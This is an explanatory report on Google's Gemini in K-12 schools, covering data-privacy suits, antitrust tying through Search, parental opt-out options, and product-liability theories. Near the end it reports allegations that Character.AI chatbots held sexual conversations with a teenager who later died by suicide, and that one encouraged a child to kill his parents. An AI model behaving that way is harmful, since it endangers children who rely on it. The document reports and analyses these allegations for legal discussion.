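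Google's education terms divide its products into core and additional services. Google shows no advertisements in core services, which include Gmail, Docs, Classroom and the Gemini app, and it says it does not use pupils' conversations with Gemini to train its AI models. Additional services, such as YouTube and Google Maps, come under Google's ordinary consumer terms, which let the company use data to improve its products and develop new ones. Google says it does not use K-12 pupils' personal information to target advertisements in either group.

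Google has treated Search as an additional service, so its promise about AI training may not cover what pupils type there. The core terms protect a pupil who asks the Gemini app about the Civil War, but they do not automatically apply if the same pupil types the question into Google Search and gets an AI Overview. Few pupils or parents would guess this, since a version of Gemini writes both answers. Google may set new terms for school Search when the November policy takes effect, and a plain promise not to train on anything pupils type there would remove the problem.

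Most people worry about data being used for advertising, and Google's promise on that is clear, but Google can still benefit in other ways. A company can learn from millions of pupils which features hold their attention, or where they get stuck, without showing them advertisements, and some of what it learns is good for pupils.

Parents have a reason to be wary of Google's assurances about children. In 2019, the company paid $170 million to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission and New York State that YouTube had illegally collected personal information from children under 13. The regulators said YouTube had tracked viewers of children's channels without asking their parents and used the data to target advertisements. That case concerned the public version of YouTube, not school accounts, but New Mexico then sued over data collection that included schools. Claims Journal (2020) reported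 that a federal judge rejected the state's argument that Google needed consent directly from parents. Google later agreed in a settlement to pay $3.8 million for a children's privacy and safety programme in the state.

### The 2025 lawsuit over student data

Parents made the fullest version of the data objection in *Schwarz v. Google*, a proposed class action filed in federal court in San Francisco on 7 April 2025. They sued on behalf of four public school pupils, two of them siblings from California and the others from Oregon and Arizona. The EdTech Law Center, which helped bring the Texas case, is one of the firms representing them, according to PogoWasRight, a privacy blog that excerpted a Bloomberg Law report.

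The parents make two main factual allegations. One is that Google secretly tracks pupils across the internet by fingerprinting their browsers. Fingerprinting can identify a computer without leaving a file on it, so blocking cookies, the small files that sites normally use to recognise visitors, does not prevent it. In one version, which Heise explains, a script tells the browser to draw some text, often where the user can't see it, and then reads back the image. Each computer draws the text slightly differently, depending on its graphics card and software. If a script on another site gets the same result, the same computer probably visited both sites.

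Heise notes that the parents do not say which kind of fingerprinting Google uses. This is a weakness, because outside experts could look for fingerprinting on a school Chromebook. A test showing that Google's code does it would be stronger evidence than a general description of how it works.

The parents also allege that Google turns pupils' data into detailed profiles and makes money from them. According to GovTech, they say Google uses the data to create and improve products it sells to schools, including some that supposedly predict pupils' performance. Some of this may be less sinister than it sounds, because a tool that shows a teacher which children are struggling with fractions has to analyse their work. The parents' case is stronger if Google keeps the data for purposes that the pupils' school never requested.

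Google called the allegations false. It said it has strong controls to protect student data, never uses the data for targeted advertising and requires schools to get parental consent when needed. If GovTech describes the lawsuit accurately, the statement about advertising does not address much of the complaint, because using pupils' data to build better school software is different from using it to target ads.

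The parents say Google's conduct violated the Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments, the federal Wiretap Act and several California laws. They want court orders and damages, including punitive damages.

In July 2025, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that schools had consented on pupils' behalf and that federal law on children's online privacy overrides the parents' state claims, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025). The parents replied in August that Google had turned laws meant to protect children's privacy into laws that undermine it (MLex, 2025). Dinzeo wrote on 20 October in *K-12 schools latest battleground in fight over Google's student data collection* (2025) that the judge would take up the question that week.

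It is unclear what the judge, Richard Seeborg, decided. Law360's *Schwarz et al v. Google LLC* (2025), a public case page, names him but includes no ruling.

Courts have ruled differently in two similar cases. Another California judge, P. Casey Pitts, refused to dismiss claims that Google let app developers collect children's data without permission, and held that the federal privacy law did not override the state claims, Courthouse News reported. That holding would weaken one of Google's arguments in *Schwarz*. But in February 2026, Renaissance Learning, which sells educational software, defeated a proposed class action over student data. Bloomberg Government's *Renaissance Learning Beats Suit Over Collection of Student Data* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs had not adequately pleaded their privacy, wiretapping and other claims. The *Schwarz* parents could face the same difficulty if they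 cannot say more about how the tracking works.

### Why schools chose Google

Schools had sound reasons to choose Google. Chromebooks were cheap and easy to manage, and the basic version of Workspace for Education is still free to public schools, though Google sells more advanced versions. The districts' brief, which is hostile to Google, says the company displaced Apple and Microsoft in about five years with low-cost laptops and free apps. School boards that chose Google because it cost less were using public money responsibly.

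Some schools also got products that were better for pupils and less profitable for Google. In 2022, YouTube introduced Player for Education, which lets teachers assign videos in Classroom without advertisements, recommendations or links to the main site. The districts complain that the player came very late, but it is hard to explain as an attempt to get children to watch more YouTube.

Free software can save a school money and also be an investment for Google. This works for both as long as the school can leave when it no longer likes the terms, which becomes harder once teachers have built years of lessons in Google Classroom. ABC News reports that Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer of the Los Angeles school district, told a school board committee that the district was not bound to Google's products if they stopped matching its priorities, and the audience applauded. A district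 that large could probably leave, but a small one with a single technician may find it much harder.

### The lawmakers' letter

The parents' lawyers say that Google used its "monopoly position in the education space to coerce schools" into taking its AI. Their press release overstates the November policy by saying that schools will lose Search if they disable Google's AI products for students. Turning off the Gemini app alone does not have that effect.

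In late October, before the parents sued, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked Google to explain its research on the risks of AI in schools, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026). After Google announced the new policy, Senator Ed Markey said it put schools in an "impossible position," according to CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026).

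Nearly 40 members of Congress backed the letter that called for a federal investigation on the day of the lawsuit. Charles (2026), in *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation*, names its leaders as Democrats Becca Balint of Vermont, Greg Casar of Texas and Pramila Jayapal of Washington. Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026) describes their complaint as a matter of antitrust law, which protects competition.

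The lawmakers wrote that Google appears to be using its dominance in search to "leap-frog the many other competitors" that offer AI tutoring. Suppose a small company offers a district an AI tutor for $5 per pupil. If the district has to accept Google's free Guided Learning to keep Search, it may decide not to pay for another tutor, even a better one. The lawmakers' claim that Google is forcing Guided Learning into Classroom is less accurate, since schools will be able to leave Gemini off there and the pressure comes through Search instead.

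The lawmakers also accused Google of using taxpayers' money to treat pupils as "guinea pigs," because the company says it is still refining Guided Learning. Software companies routinely refine their products, so this alone doesn't prove the charge. The charge is stronger if Google makes the tool a default for pupils in January, after a short pilot, without showing that it works for young children. The claim about taxpayers' money is only partly right, because schools spend public money on Chromebooks and paid upgrades but get the basic software for free.

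Chris Mufarrige, who runs consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, would not tell senators whether the agency had opened an investigation. His job covers privacy and misleading claims. A separate part of the agency handles competition, so his answer is little evidence of whether anyone there is looking at the antitrust complaint.

### Whether the condition on Search is illegal tying

Tying means selling one product only to customers who also take another. A printer company would be tying if it sold printers only to people who bought its ink. American antitrust law does not ban every arrangement like this. Broadly, a person challenging one has to show that:

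- the two things are separate products;
- the seller makes customers take the second to get the first;
- the seller has enough power over the first product to force the choice;
- the arrangement affects a substantial amount of business in the second.

Google's condition on Search clearly meets the second test, because Google announced it. It is less clear whether Search and its AI are separate products, as the first test requires. Google says that AI is so deeply integrated into Search that they are one product. But courts consider whether customers want the two separately. Los Angeles has removed the AI summaries from its pupils' screens, and many schools would clearly take Search without AI if Google offered it. Courts have also given software makers some freedom to add features, since almost every new feature was once a separate product.

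Earlier rulings help Google's critics argue that it has market power. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in a Justice Department case that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general internet search, where it handled about 90% of queries. It did this largely by paying companies such as Apple to make Google the default search engine. In 2025, another federal court found that Google had illegally tied together two products used to sell online advertising.

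Mehta's ruling, however, was about how Google reached the public through phones and browsers. Few phone users bother to change their default search engine, but a school administrator can change it for every pupil at once. A court might therefore find that Google has less power over schools than over consumers. In September 2025, Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Search or the Gemini app, and from requiring companies to distribute either product in order to license its other apps. The remedy shows he was worried that Google would use its strength in search to win in AI. It probably does not cover the November policy, which concerns AI features inside Search. Google has appealed.

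News reports have named no antitrust claim in the parents' complaint, despite the talk of monopoly in the press release. Google's dominance seems to be mainly background, meant to explain why schools gave in.

There may be a good legal reason for this. In *Jefferson Parish v. Hyde*, a 1984 case about a hospital that made surgery patients use the anesthesiologists it chose, the Supreme Court explained that tying harms competition when it takes customers away from rival sellers. If a customer did not want the second product from anyone, no rival has lost a sale. The parents mainly demand a classroom without Gemini, and most of them presumably don't want another company's chatbot instead. A company that sells AI tutoring, or a district that wanted to buy it, would be better placed to bring an antitrust case.

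## Can a family refuse AI that the school has accepted?

A family usually cannot refuse classroom AI without the school's help. A district can turn Gemini off for one child, but Google gives parents no way to do this themselves on school accounts, and no federal law clearly requires the district to agree to a parent's request.

Google's customer is the district, which signs the contract, manages the accounts and usually owns the laptops. Convenience explains much of this, since a teacher with 25 pupils would not want 25 versions of Classroom. Another reason is student-records law, which lets schools share pupils' records with a software company without asking parents, but only if the school keeps direct control over how the company uses them. Taking instructions from parents instead would be hard to reconcile with that rule, although a school can pass on a parent's wishes.

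### One family's options

Suppose an 11-year-old girl has just started sixth grade in a district that has turned on the Gemini app, Gemini in Classroom and Search. Her parents don't want her to use any of them.

A family would probably ask their child's teacher first. The teacher can let her write an essay on paper, or excuse her from using a study notebook that Gemini has built. But the teacher can't remove the Gemini tab from her screen, because the administrator controls it. A sixth-grader may also have six teachers to ask. In some lessons, a child who doesn't use AI would have little else to do. Pupils in the Ohio class in Jiang's article were learning how to write prompts for Gemini, so a child who didn't use it would have missed the lesson.

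The district can do much more, because an organizational unit in the Admin console can contain a single account. An administrator could create a unit, move the girl's account into it, and turn off the Gemini app and Gemini Notebook there. The Gemini tab would disappear from Classroom, and her documents and assignments would work as before.

This is easy to do for one child but tedious for several hundred, because someone has to update the units as pupils change grades and schools. Google's console makes it easier for an administrator to leave a service off for everyone and then turn it on for a list of accounts, such as those of children whose parents have agreed.

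Search is harder to deal with. From January, the district could presumably turn Search off for her unit, but then she would lose Google's search engine while her classmates kept it. It could instead install an extension that hides the AI answers on her account alone. Her parents could also teach her to use "Web," a filter that Google added in 2024 to show only links. If the filter is still available in January, she will have to remember to click it each time, and she is 11.

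The parents might try refusing to sign the district's technology form. But if one signature covers the laptop, email, Google Classroom and AI, they can refuse the AI only by refusing everything, which leaves their daughter with no way to hand in her work.

Buying their daughter a laptop would change less than parents might expect, because the district's settings still apply when she signs in to Chrome with her school account. If she signs in with a personal account, her parents can use Google's parental controls, but she usually can't reach her school's classes in Classroom. She would therefore use the school account for every assignment, which is when her parents most want to keep Gemini away from her.

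Changing schools is the most drastic option. Other public schools probably use Google too, so the family would have to find one that had turned the AI off. A private school costs money, although some states, including Texas, now help with the fees. Homeschooling would take the girl away from Google's school products, but it would take up a parent's working day.

Even a complete refusal at school would not keep her away from AI. *Agency in the Algorithm* (2026), from the education policy nonprofit Bellwether, cites a 2026 study of American children in which about one in five 10- to 12-year-olds reported using generative AI apps on their devices.

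Long before Gemini existed, parents complained that they could not refuse Google's school products. In *M.K. v. Google*, described by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a pupil's elementary school closed during the pandemic in March 2020 and moved lessons to a Google platform. The family said the district offered no opt-out and no other way to get an education.

### What districts offer families

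According to Chicago Public Schools' *AI Guidance for Families*, schools will tell parents which generative AI tools their classes use and how to opt out. Each school sets its own procedure, and the district supplies a sample form that schools can adapt.

The guidance does not cover what an excused child will do during the lesson, or whether the school will turn the tool off on that child's account. How useful the promise is depends on these details. If the Gemini button stays on the screen, a child whose parents have opted out has to avoid using it without help.

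The opt-out also has little to do with Gemini for now. In August, Chicago dropped a plan to give Gemini to high school students this year but kept an AI-assisted literacy tool for younger children, according to Eng's *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year* (2026).

When parents register their children online, Laredo ISD, a Texas school district, asks them to acknowledge that lessons use AI. This informs parents but doesn't give them a choice, and a district could later mistake the acknowledgment for agreement.

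Forms that do ask for consent can also have drawbacks. Under an *AI Sample Parent Consent Form* for California schools, parents who allow their child to use AI agree to "assume any risk" and waive claims against the school over that use, including claims about student privacy. Such a form protects the district at least as much as the child, so even a parent who likes AI might have good reason not to sign it.

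New York and Los Angeles have made the decision for families with their one-year moratoriums. New York's exempts assistive technology in a disabled pupil's education plan and the tools English learners need, according to New York City Public Schools' *AI and Screen Time Policy Updates*. Parents in either city who object to AI therefore have less to refuse this year, but those who want it for a sixth-grader without these needs cannot opt in.

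### What the privacy laws let parents refuse

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the main federal law on children's data, requires online companies to notify parents and get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It would protect the girl in sixth grade but not a brother in ninth grade.

COPPA is also a law about data, so it would not apply to a chatbot that wrote a child's every essay but collected nothing about her. Parents who object that Gemini does their children's thinking can use the law only indirectly, by refusing the data collection that the product depends on.

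In schools, parents may not have even that right to refuse. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long said that a company can treat the school as the parents' agent and accept its consent. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the company must fully disclose its practices and use the data only for the school's benefit and for no other commercial purpose.

When New Mexico sued Google, the federal court there accepted in September 2020 that the company could rely on schools, according to Hunton, another law firm. The judge wrote that direct notice to parents "might be preferred in a perfect world," but the law required only a reasonable effort, as Claims Journal's *US Judge Dismisses New Mexico Privacy Claims Against Google* (2020) reports.

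Google's contracts may give parents more power than that ruling did. ZwillGen says the contracts required schools to get parental consent before offering additional services. Google has treated Search as one of these, so parents who never agreed to it would have grounds to ask the district to turn off Search, including AI Overviews, for their child. The Gemini chatbot app, however, is a core service, which needs only the school's agreement.

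Parents could also argue that consent to an old product does not cover a new one. COPPA requires new consent when a company materially changes what it does with children's data. The *Letter to FTC re Google Gemini* (2025), from the advocacy groups EPIC and Fairplay, argues that offering a child an AI chat service is clearly such a change. The letter is about Google's plans for children's family accounts, but a school that accepted Google's terms to get Docs could also ask whether adding Gemini is a material change. F3 Law's *Legal Considerations for AI in Education* (2026) advises school districts to ask for notice when a company adds AI, because the addition may exceed what the district originally agreed to.

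The FTC did not settle who gives consent when it revised the COPPA rule in 2025. It had proposed writing the schools' role into the rule, but left this out because the Education Department was planning changes to the student-records rules. Schools and companies still depend on the older guidance. The new rule requires separate parental consent before a company discloses a child's data to others for purposes that are not integral to its service, and the FTC counted training AI as one of those purposes. This requirement helps parents less against Google, which builds its own AI and does not need to send the data to anyone else.

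The student-records law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), normally requires a parent's consent before a school discloses a child's records. It makes an exception for "school officials," who can include outside companies doing work the school would otherwise do itself. F3 Law says educational software typically falls within this exception. Under the exception, Google may use the records only for purposes the school has authorized.

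Parents also have a federal right to inspect the materials used to teach their children. This right works well for textbooks, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so parents cannot read its answers in advance.

Parents cannot sue a company directly under COPPA, which leaves enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. In 2002, the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* that individuals could not sue under Section 1983 to enforce FERPA's privacy rules. These limits may help explain why the Texas parents rely on a constitutional right instead.

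### Whether a school can sign for parents

Courts have been less willing to let schools sign away families' other rights. In the leading dispute, parents sued IXL Learning, which sells learning software to school districts, over the collection and sale of their children's data. Julie Liddell's EdTech Law Center represented them. IXL tried to move the case into arbitration, a private process that would have kept it from a judge and jury. The parents had signed nothing, but their school districts had accepted IXL's terms, which included an arbitration clause.

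IXL argued that COPPA made the districts the parents' agents. The FTC (2024) disputed this in a brief. Commissioner Ferguson pointed out in a separate statement that the law does not generally bind people to a contract they never agreed to.

In *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc*, the trial judge, Rita Lin, sided with the parents. IXL had relied on a 1999 FTC comment that the agency's COPPA rule did not prevent schools from acting as parents' agents when agreeing to data collection. Lin found nothing in COPPA or the rule that made schools the parents' agents when they signed contracts with educational companies. She also found no basis for treating schools as agents in the ordinary law of agency, K-12 Dive reports.

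An agent normally works under the control of the person it represents, as an estate agent does for a seller. In *Can EdTech Vendors Force Parents into Arbitration?*, Goldman notes that the court saw no evidence of parents directing the districts' decisions. This helped the parents against IXL, because a district that doesn't work for them can't sign away their right to sue. But it also means the family with the 11-year-old can't order their district to turn off Gemini.

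On appeal, IXL cited a term in which schools declared they had authority to consent for parents. The Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument on 13 April. Under California law, a company that claims someone acted as an agent must prove it, and the supposed agent's own word is not enough.

The parents did not win outright. Berg's *Parents Must Prove They Can't Refuse Arbitration, 9th Circ. Says* (2026) reports that the appeals court sent part of the case back to Lin because she had put the burden of proof on the wrong side when she considered whether the parents had accepted the terms themselves. The law firm Miller Nash discusses this possible acceptance as acceptance through continued use. The parents had quoted IXL's terms at length in their complaint, which made it harder to argue that they did not know about them.

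That part of the ruling could matter to any family that objects to Gemini. If a child keeps using required software after her parents have read the terms, a company may say that they agreed. The parents could reply that they had no real choice. Heise reports that the parents in *Schwarz v. Google*, the case over student data, argue that consent cannot be voluntary when the law makes children attend school, and that Google scattered the information parents would need across more than 20 documents. Google says the schools' consent is enough.

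No judge in the IXL rulings said that schools can't consent to data collection. A judge could accept a school's consent to the collection and still let the parents take a dispute to court.

### The constitutional argument

The Texas parents base their Section 1983 claim on due process, according to Faisal. News reports do not set out the reasoning, but it probably runs like this:

1. The Constitution protects parents' right to direct their children's upbringing and education.
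2. Google violates that right when it puts Gemini in front of children at school and gives their parents no way to refuse.
3. Google does this through public schools, so it is using the state's authority, and parents can sue it as they could sue a public official.

Parents' right to direct their children's upbringing is well established. In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), the Supreme Court overturned a teacher's conviction for teaching a child to read in German, which state law forbade. Two years later, in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters*, it struck down an Oregon law that required nearly all children to attend public schools. In *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), it ruled for a mother after a state court had ordered more visits between her daughters and their grandparents than she wanted. The Court's main opinion called parents' interest in the care of their children perhaps the oldest liberty it recognized.

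That right is much harder to extend into a public classroom. Lower courts have generally read *Meyer* and *Pierce* as letting parents choose a school but not change how it teaches. In *Fields v. Palmdale School District* (2005), for instance, the Ninth Circuit ruled against California parents whose elementary school children had been asked about sex in a survey. Judges in such cases worry that if every parent had a constitutional veto, a school might need a separate curriculum for each child.

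The court in Marshall has to follow the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas. In *Littlefield v. Forney Independent School District* (2001), the Fifth Circuit upheld a Texas district's compulsory uniforms despite parents' objections. It required only that the policy be rationally related to a legitimate goal. A school could meet that test by saying that pupils need to learn to use AI, even if the evidence that Gemini helps them learn is thin.

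The parents might reply that a chatbot is not a teaching method in the usual sense because, unlike a textbook, it can ask a child how she is feeling, remember her answer and keep talking after bedtime. If Gemini has private conversations with children about their families, the objection seems to be more about who raises the child than about homework. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but it fits the allegations about emotional harm much better than those about essays and algebra.

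A recent Supreme Court order gives some support to the Texas parents' due process claim. In *Mirabelli v. Bonta*, decided in March 2026, parents challenged California policies that led schools to keep a child's gender transition from them. The Court found that the parents were likely to win, both on religious freedom and on the same due process right. The due process finding does not depend on religion, so it is useful to the Texas parents.

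*Mirabelli* was an emergency order, though, and its facts were quite different. State policy kept parents from learning something important about a child's mental health. Under that ruling, parents who know about Gemini and dislike it have a weaker case than parents who did not know their child could use it, like Emma's in North Carolina. The parents in *Mirabelli* were also challenging the state, not a company.

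### Why the storybook ruling may not help

In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court gave some parents the kind of opt-out that the Texas families lack. Montgomery County, Maryland, had introduced storybooks with gay and transgender characters in its elementary schools. It let parents withdraw their children from those lessons at first, then stopped, partly because so many were asking. Muslim and Christian parents sued. The Court voted six to three to order the schools to notify the parents in advance and excuse their children from the lessons while the case continued.

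The majority relied on the First Amendment's protection of religion. It found that the lessons substantially burdened parents' ability to raise their children in their faith, so the school board needed a very strong reason for refusing. A parent who thinks Gemini will make a child lazy, or who distrusts Google, doesn't get this protection because the objection isn't religious.

Some families could make a religious claim. A parent might believe, as a matter of faith, that a child should take moral questions to family or clergy rather than a machine. That parent would still have to show that Gemini substantially interferes with the child's religious upbringing. A successful claim would excuse only children with a similar objection from using Gemini.

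Opt-out letters citing the ruling soon circulated. The *Massachusetts Parent Opt-Out Notice* (2025) from Pacific Justice Institute, a religious-liberty law group, cites *Mahmoud* and a state law on sex education. A family could copy the format to object to AI, but the legal authority cited in the letter would not carry over.

State law may be more useful. Texas lets parents temporarily remove a child from a class or activity that conflicts with their "religious or moral beliefs" if they tell the teacher in writing. They can't use this to avoid a test or to keep a child out of a subject for a whole semester. A Texas parent with a moral objection to AI could probably use the law to take a child out of a particular lesson on Gemini, but it was not written for a button that is on the screen all year.

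### Whether Google acts for the state

The Constitution mostly restrains governments, so Section 1983 applies to private companies only in special circumstances. The most relevant ruling on school software is *Q.J. v. PowerSchool Holdings, LLC* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Chicago required all its public school students to use Naviance, a college-planning website owned by PowerSchool. A student alleged that the company had violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches by letting another firm record what students did on the site.

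Judge Jorge Alonso dismissed the Section 1983 claims in August 2025, even though Naviance was compulsory. He went through the situations in which a private company can count as part of the state:

- The government controls the company, or pressures it so strongly that the choice is really the government's. The student compared PowerSchool to firms that look after prisoners or children in state care. Alonso replied that handling student data was nothing like having custody of people who depend on the state for their safety.
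- The company performs a job that only the state has traditionally done. Education fails this test, because private schools have always existed, and so does keeping educational records.
- The company and officials act together to violate someone's rights. Alonso saw no sign that Chicago's schools had joined in the improper data collection or could have foreseen it.

The Texas parents will have trouble with the first of these because they say Google coerced the schools, while the test is whether the government coerced the company. Blaming Google for forcing Gemini on reluctant districts also makes it look less likely that Google was carrying out the government's wishes.

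The parents have a better argument that Google and the districts acted together. In the PowerSchool case, Chicago apparently did not know what was happening to its students' data, but a district that enables Gemini knows it is giving pupils a chatbot. The parents object to the product itself, which the school chose to provide, so a judge might see a closer partnership here. But companies routinely sell things to schools without becoming part of the state. The parents also accuse Google of abusing the districts' trust, which makes it less likely that the two were working together.

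Alonso's decision does not bind the court in Texas, and it concerned searches, not parental rights. But his reasoning comes largely from Supreme Court cases that do bind that court. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), for example, the Supreme Court held that a private school that got nearly all its money from public sources was not a state actor when it fired employees. The parents would need to win both on Google's role and on how far their right extends inside a classroom. The law is against them on both points, so this is probably the least likely of their claims to succeed.

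Suing the school districts would avoid the question of whether Google acts for the state, because a public school district plainly does. But the parents would then face the cases on teaching methods without a large company to blame. They would also have to sue each district separately, and Google's default settings would not change.

### Three rules for one class

Even if families have no legal right to refuse AI, they might deserve one. Schools have reasonable grounds for resisting, because elected boards choose the curriculum on behalf of every family, and a teacher who has to prepare two versions of a lesson has less time for each. But many schools already excuse children from sex education, and California lets pupils with a moral objection to dissecting animals do another project if the teacher thinks a suitable one is possible.

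In an invented sixth-grade class of 24, six families object to Gemini, ten want it, and eight never answer letters from the school. The table assumes that the six families who object fill in the form.

| Rule | Pupils with Gemini | Pupils without it | What happens to the eight who don't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 | 24 | They go without |
| Opt-out | 18 | 6 | They get Gemini |
| Opt-in | 10 | 14 | They go without |

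Removing generative AI from the classroom is the simplest option for the teacher, who plans one lesson for everyone. It also leaves no child out, and parents don't have to watch for a form. Fairplay's *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026) shows how a district could do this. The district would buy no new generative AI for students and would have three months to deal with the products they already use. Spell-checkers and older adaptive software could stay.

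However, the ten families who wanted Gemini lose it, including any whose child has no one at home to explain fractions. A pupil with a disability could lose something more important, such as help turning speech into clear writing. New York's exceptions address this, but the parents' main demand in the lawsuit might not, because it would leave a district without any Gemini to offer as an exception.

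An opt-out respects the six families' wishes and leaves the others alone, but parents can only use it if they know there is something to refuse. The parents in Berkeley who heard that the Gemini site was blocked would have had no reason to ask for an opt-out form for Search. The six children may also feel singled out, and they could get lower marks for homework if their classmates get answers from a chatbot. If the results of the Turkish experiment apply here, they might then do better in the exam. They will probably still see Gemini's output in group projects.

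If parents do not respond to an opt-in request, their child does not use the product. Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' group, has written a model opt-in policy. Schools would tell parents every year which AI tools they use and why, and would need written consent before a child used any of them. Parents could change their minds at any time, and schools could not penalize a child who did not use the tools.

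This gives parents the most control, but it is hard on teachers. With 14 of 24 pupils unable to take part, most teachers would stop using AI in class, and the ten families who said yes would benefit very little. Some of the eight families who didn't reply will be indifferent, but others may work long hours or may not read English well, and their children could miss a useful tool because of an unreturned form.

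Focal News' *Berkeley Parent Joins Federal Lawsuit Seeking to Remove Google's Gemini AI* (2026) says the parents would accept an opt-out as the alternative to removal. But their fallback demand is for parental consent, which is an opt-in, and the difference determines what happens to eight children in this class.

The case for an opt-in is strongest in the early grades, where nobody has good evidence on what years of chatbot use will do and a six-year-old can't be expected to resist clicking a chatbot button. For high school students, who are closer to jobs and colleges that use AI, an opt-out with a proper alternative assignment seems a fair compromise. It would put little burden on a school if AI is used only in occasional lessons. Bellwether reports that districts that moved quickly without their communities' support are now pulling back, so a school that wants to keep using AI has its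 own reasons to let families refuse it.

These rules are hard to apply to search. A school can excuse a child from a Gemini assignment, but almost every subject involves looking things up. Until Google lets an administrator turn off AI answers for one account and keep the links, a family that refuses AI answers will have to give up Google Search at school or hope that the district can hide the answers.

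## What would the parents have to prove in court?

Product liability law deals mostly with physical injuries, so the parents could have a weak legal claim even if they are right that pupils learn less when a chatbot does their algebra, for example.

What the parents have to prove also changes as the case goes on. At first, a judge assumes their factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then help them. Later they need evidence. Most chatbot rulings come from the early stage, so they show which claims a court will hear but not whether those claims will win.

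### Whether the families have standing

To have standing to seek an injunction in federal court, the parents must show that a concrete injury is happening or about to happen, that Google is causing it, and that the injunction would probably fix it. Past harm alone is not enough. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could not get an order restricting chokeholds, because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again.

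Lost learning can probably count as an injury if a parent can describe it, such as a child who used to solve equations and now can't. That child may also lose more if the chatbot stays. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court said that a risk of harm can support an injunction if it is substantial and imminent. A child who does homework with Gemini every night therefore has a much stronger claim than one who doesn't use it.

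The parents may have to show an injury, not just object to Gemini's presence. In July 2026, a California federal judge dismissed a class action by users who said Google had activated Gemini in three of its services without their consent. According to Mealey's *AI Privacy Suit Against Google Dismissed For Lack Of Alleged Specific Harm* (2026), the users had not shown an injury, though the judge let them try again.

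The mother who worries about monitoring her son's keystrokes might argue that having to monitor them is itself an injury. But in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that people cannot create standing by taking precautions against a speculative harm. Her monitoring would count as an injury only if the danger is real and imminent.

Google will probably argue that the November policy removes the danger, because from January any harm will depend on choices by schools that are not in the case. A similar argument worked in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Social media users wanted to stop federal officials from pressing platforms to take down posts, but the platforms had made many of the decisions to remove posts themselves, and the users could not show that officials were likely to cause more removals.

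According to Faisal, the parents answer that Google has built its AI so deeply into its school products that schools cannot reliably switch it off. This claim is hard to reconcile with the Gemini chatbot's settings, which let an administrator remove it. The claim is much stronger for Search, which schools cannot have without AI.

The timing also helps the parents. Courts judge standing as of the date of filing, and the August default still applied when the parents sued on 1 December. If Google later argues that the January change has ended the dispute, it will have to show that it is unlikely to return to the August default, and it has already announced two different defaults in 2026. However, Google announced the January change four weeks before the parents sued, so it doesn't look like an attempt to avoid this case.

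The parents need standing for each order they request, but one plaintiff with standing is enough for each. For example, to get an order requiring an off switch for AI in Search, they need a plaintiff child whose district wants Search without AI and can't get it.

### Whether Gemini is a product

Strict product liability applies even if the manufacturer was careful. The law developed around physical things such as cars and chairs, and courts have generally not applied it to services and ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guidebook lost their case against the publisher, because the information in a book is not a product.

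The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, and Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*.

Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She distinguished allegations about the chatbots' words, such as sexual conversations, from allegations about the app's design, including the lack of an age check and the way the chatbots appeared to type like a person. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, not from ideas expressed in it. She drew partly on a Florida case in which a court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product after a crash.

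Several of the Texas parents' objections are clearly about design. Google chose to turn on Gemini in Classroom by default and to put AI Overviews in Search without an off switch. The homework objection is harder to classify, because a worked algebra solution is information, much like the text of the mushroom guide, but Google decides whether its chatbot gives a pupil the solution or a hint.

Google argued in *Garcia* that it neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Conway still let the claims against Google proceed, on the theory that it had supplied a component and knowingly helped the company that made it. This defence would not help Google in Texas, because it makes and distributes Gemini itself.

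A judge in Marshall does not have to follow Conway, and AI companies still dispute her view. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argued in three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT cannot be a product. In a group of California cases, OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service." According to the National Law Review, that description will probably decide the product claims if a court accepts it.

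Some scholars also think strict liability is a bad fit for AI. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), argues that it could discourage companies from releasing systems that do more good than harm. This is a reasonable objection to an order removing Gemini from every school, but a weaker one to an order that adds a switch.

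### How the Character.AI cases ended

No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. In July 2025 she refused to allow an early appeal, and in January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle Garcia's case along with others in Colorado, New York and Texas.

The Texas case was in the same federal district as the Gemini lawsuit. Two children and their parents alleged that Character.AI had exposed the children to sexual and violent content. They also alleged that one chatbot had encouraged a child to kill his parents for limiting his screen time, according to Law360's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC*. Google and the app's founders said the case belonged in arbitration under Character.AI's terms, even though the parents hadn't signed them, as MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025) reports.

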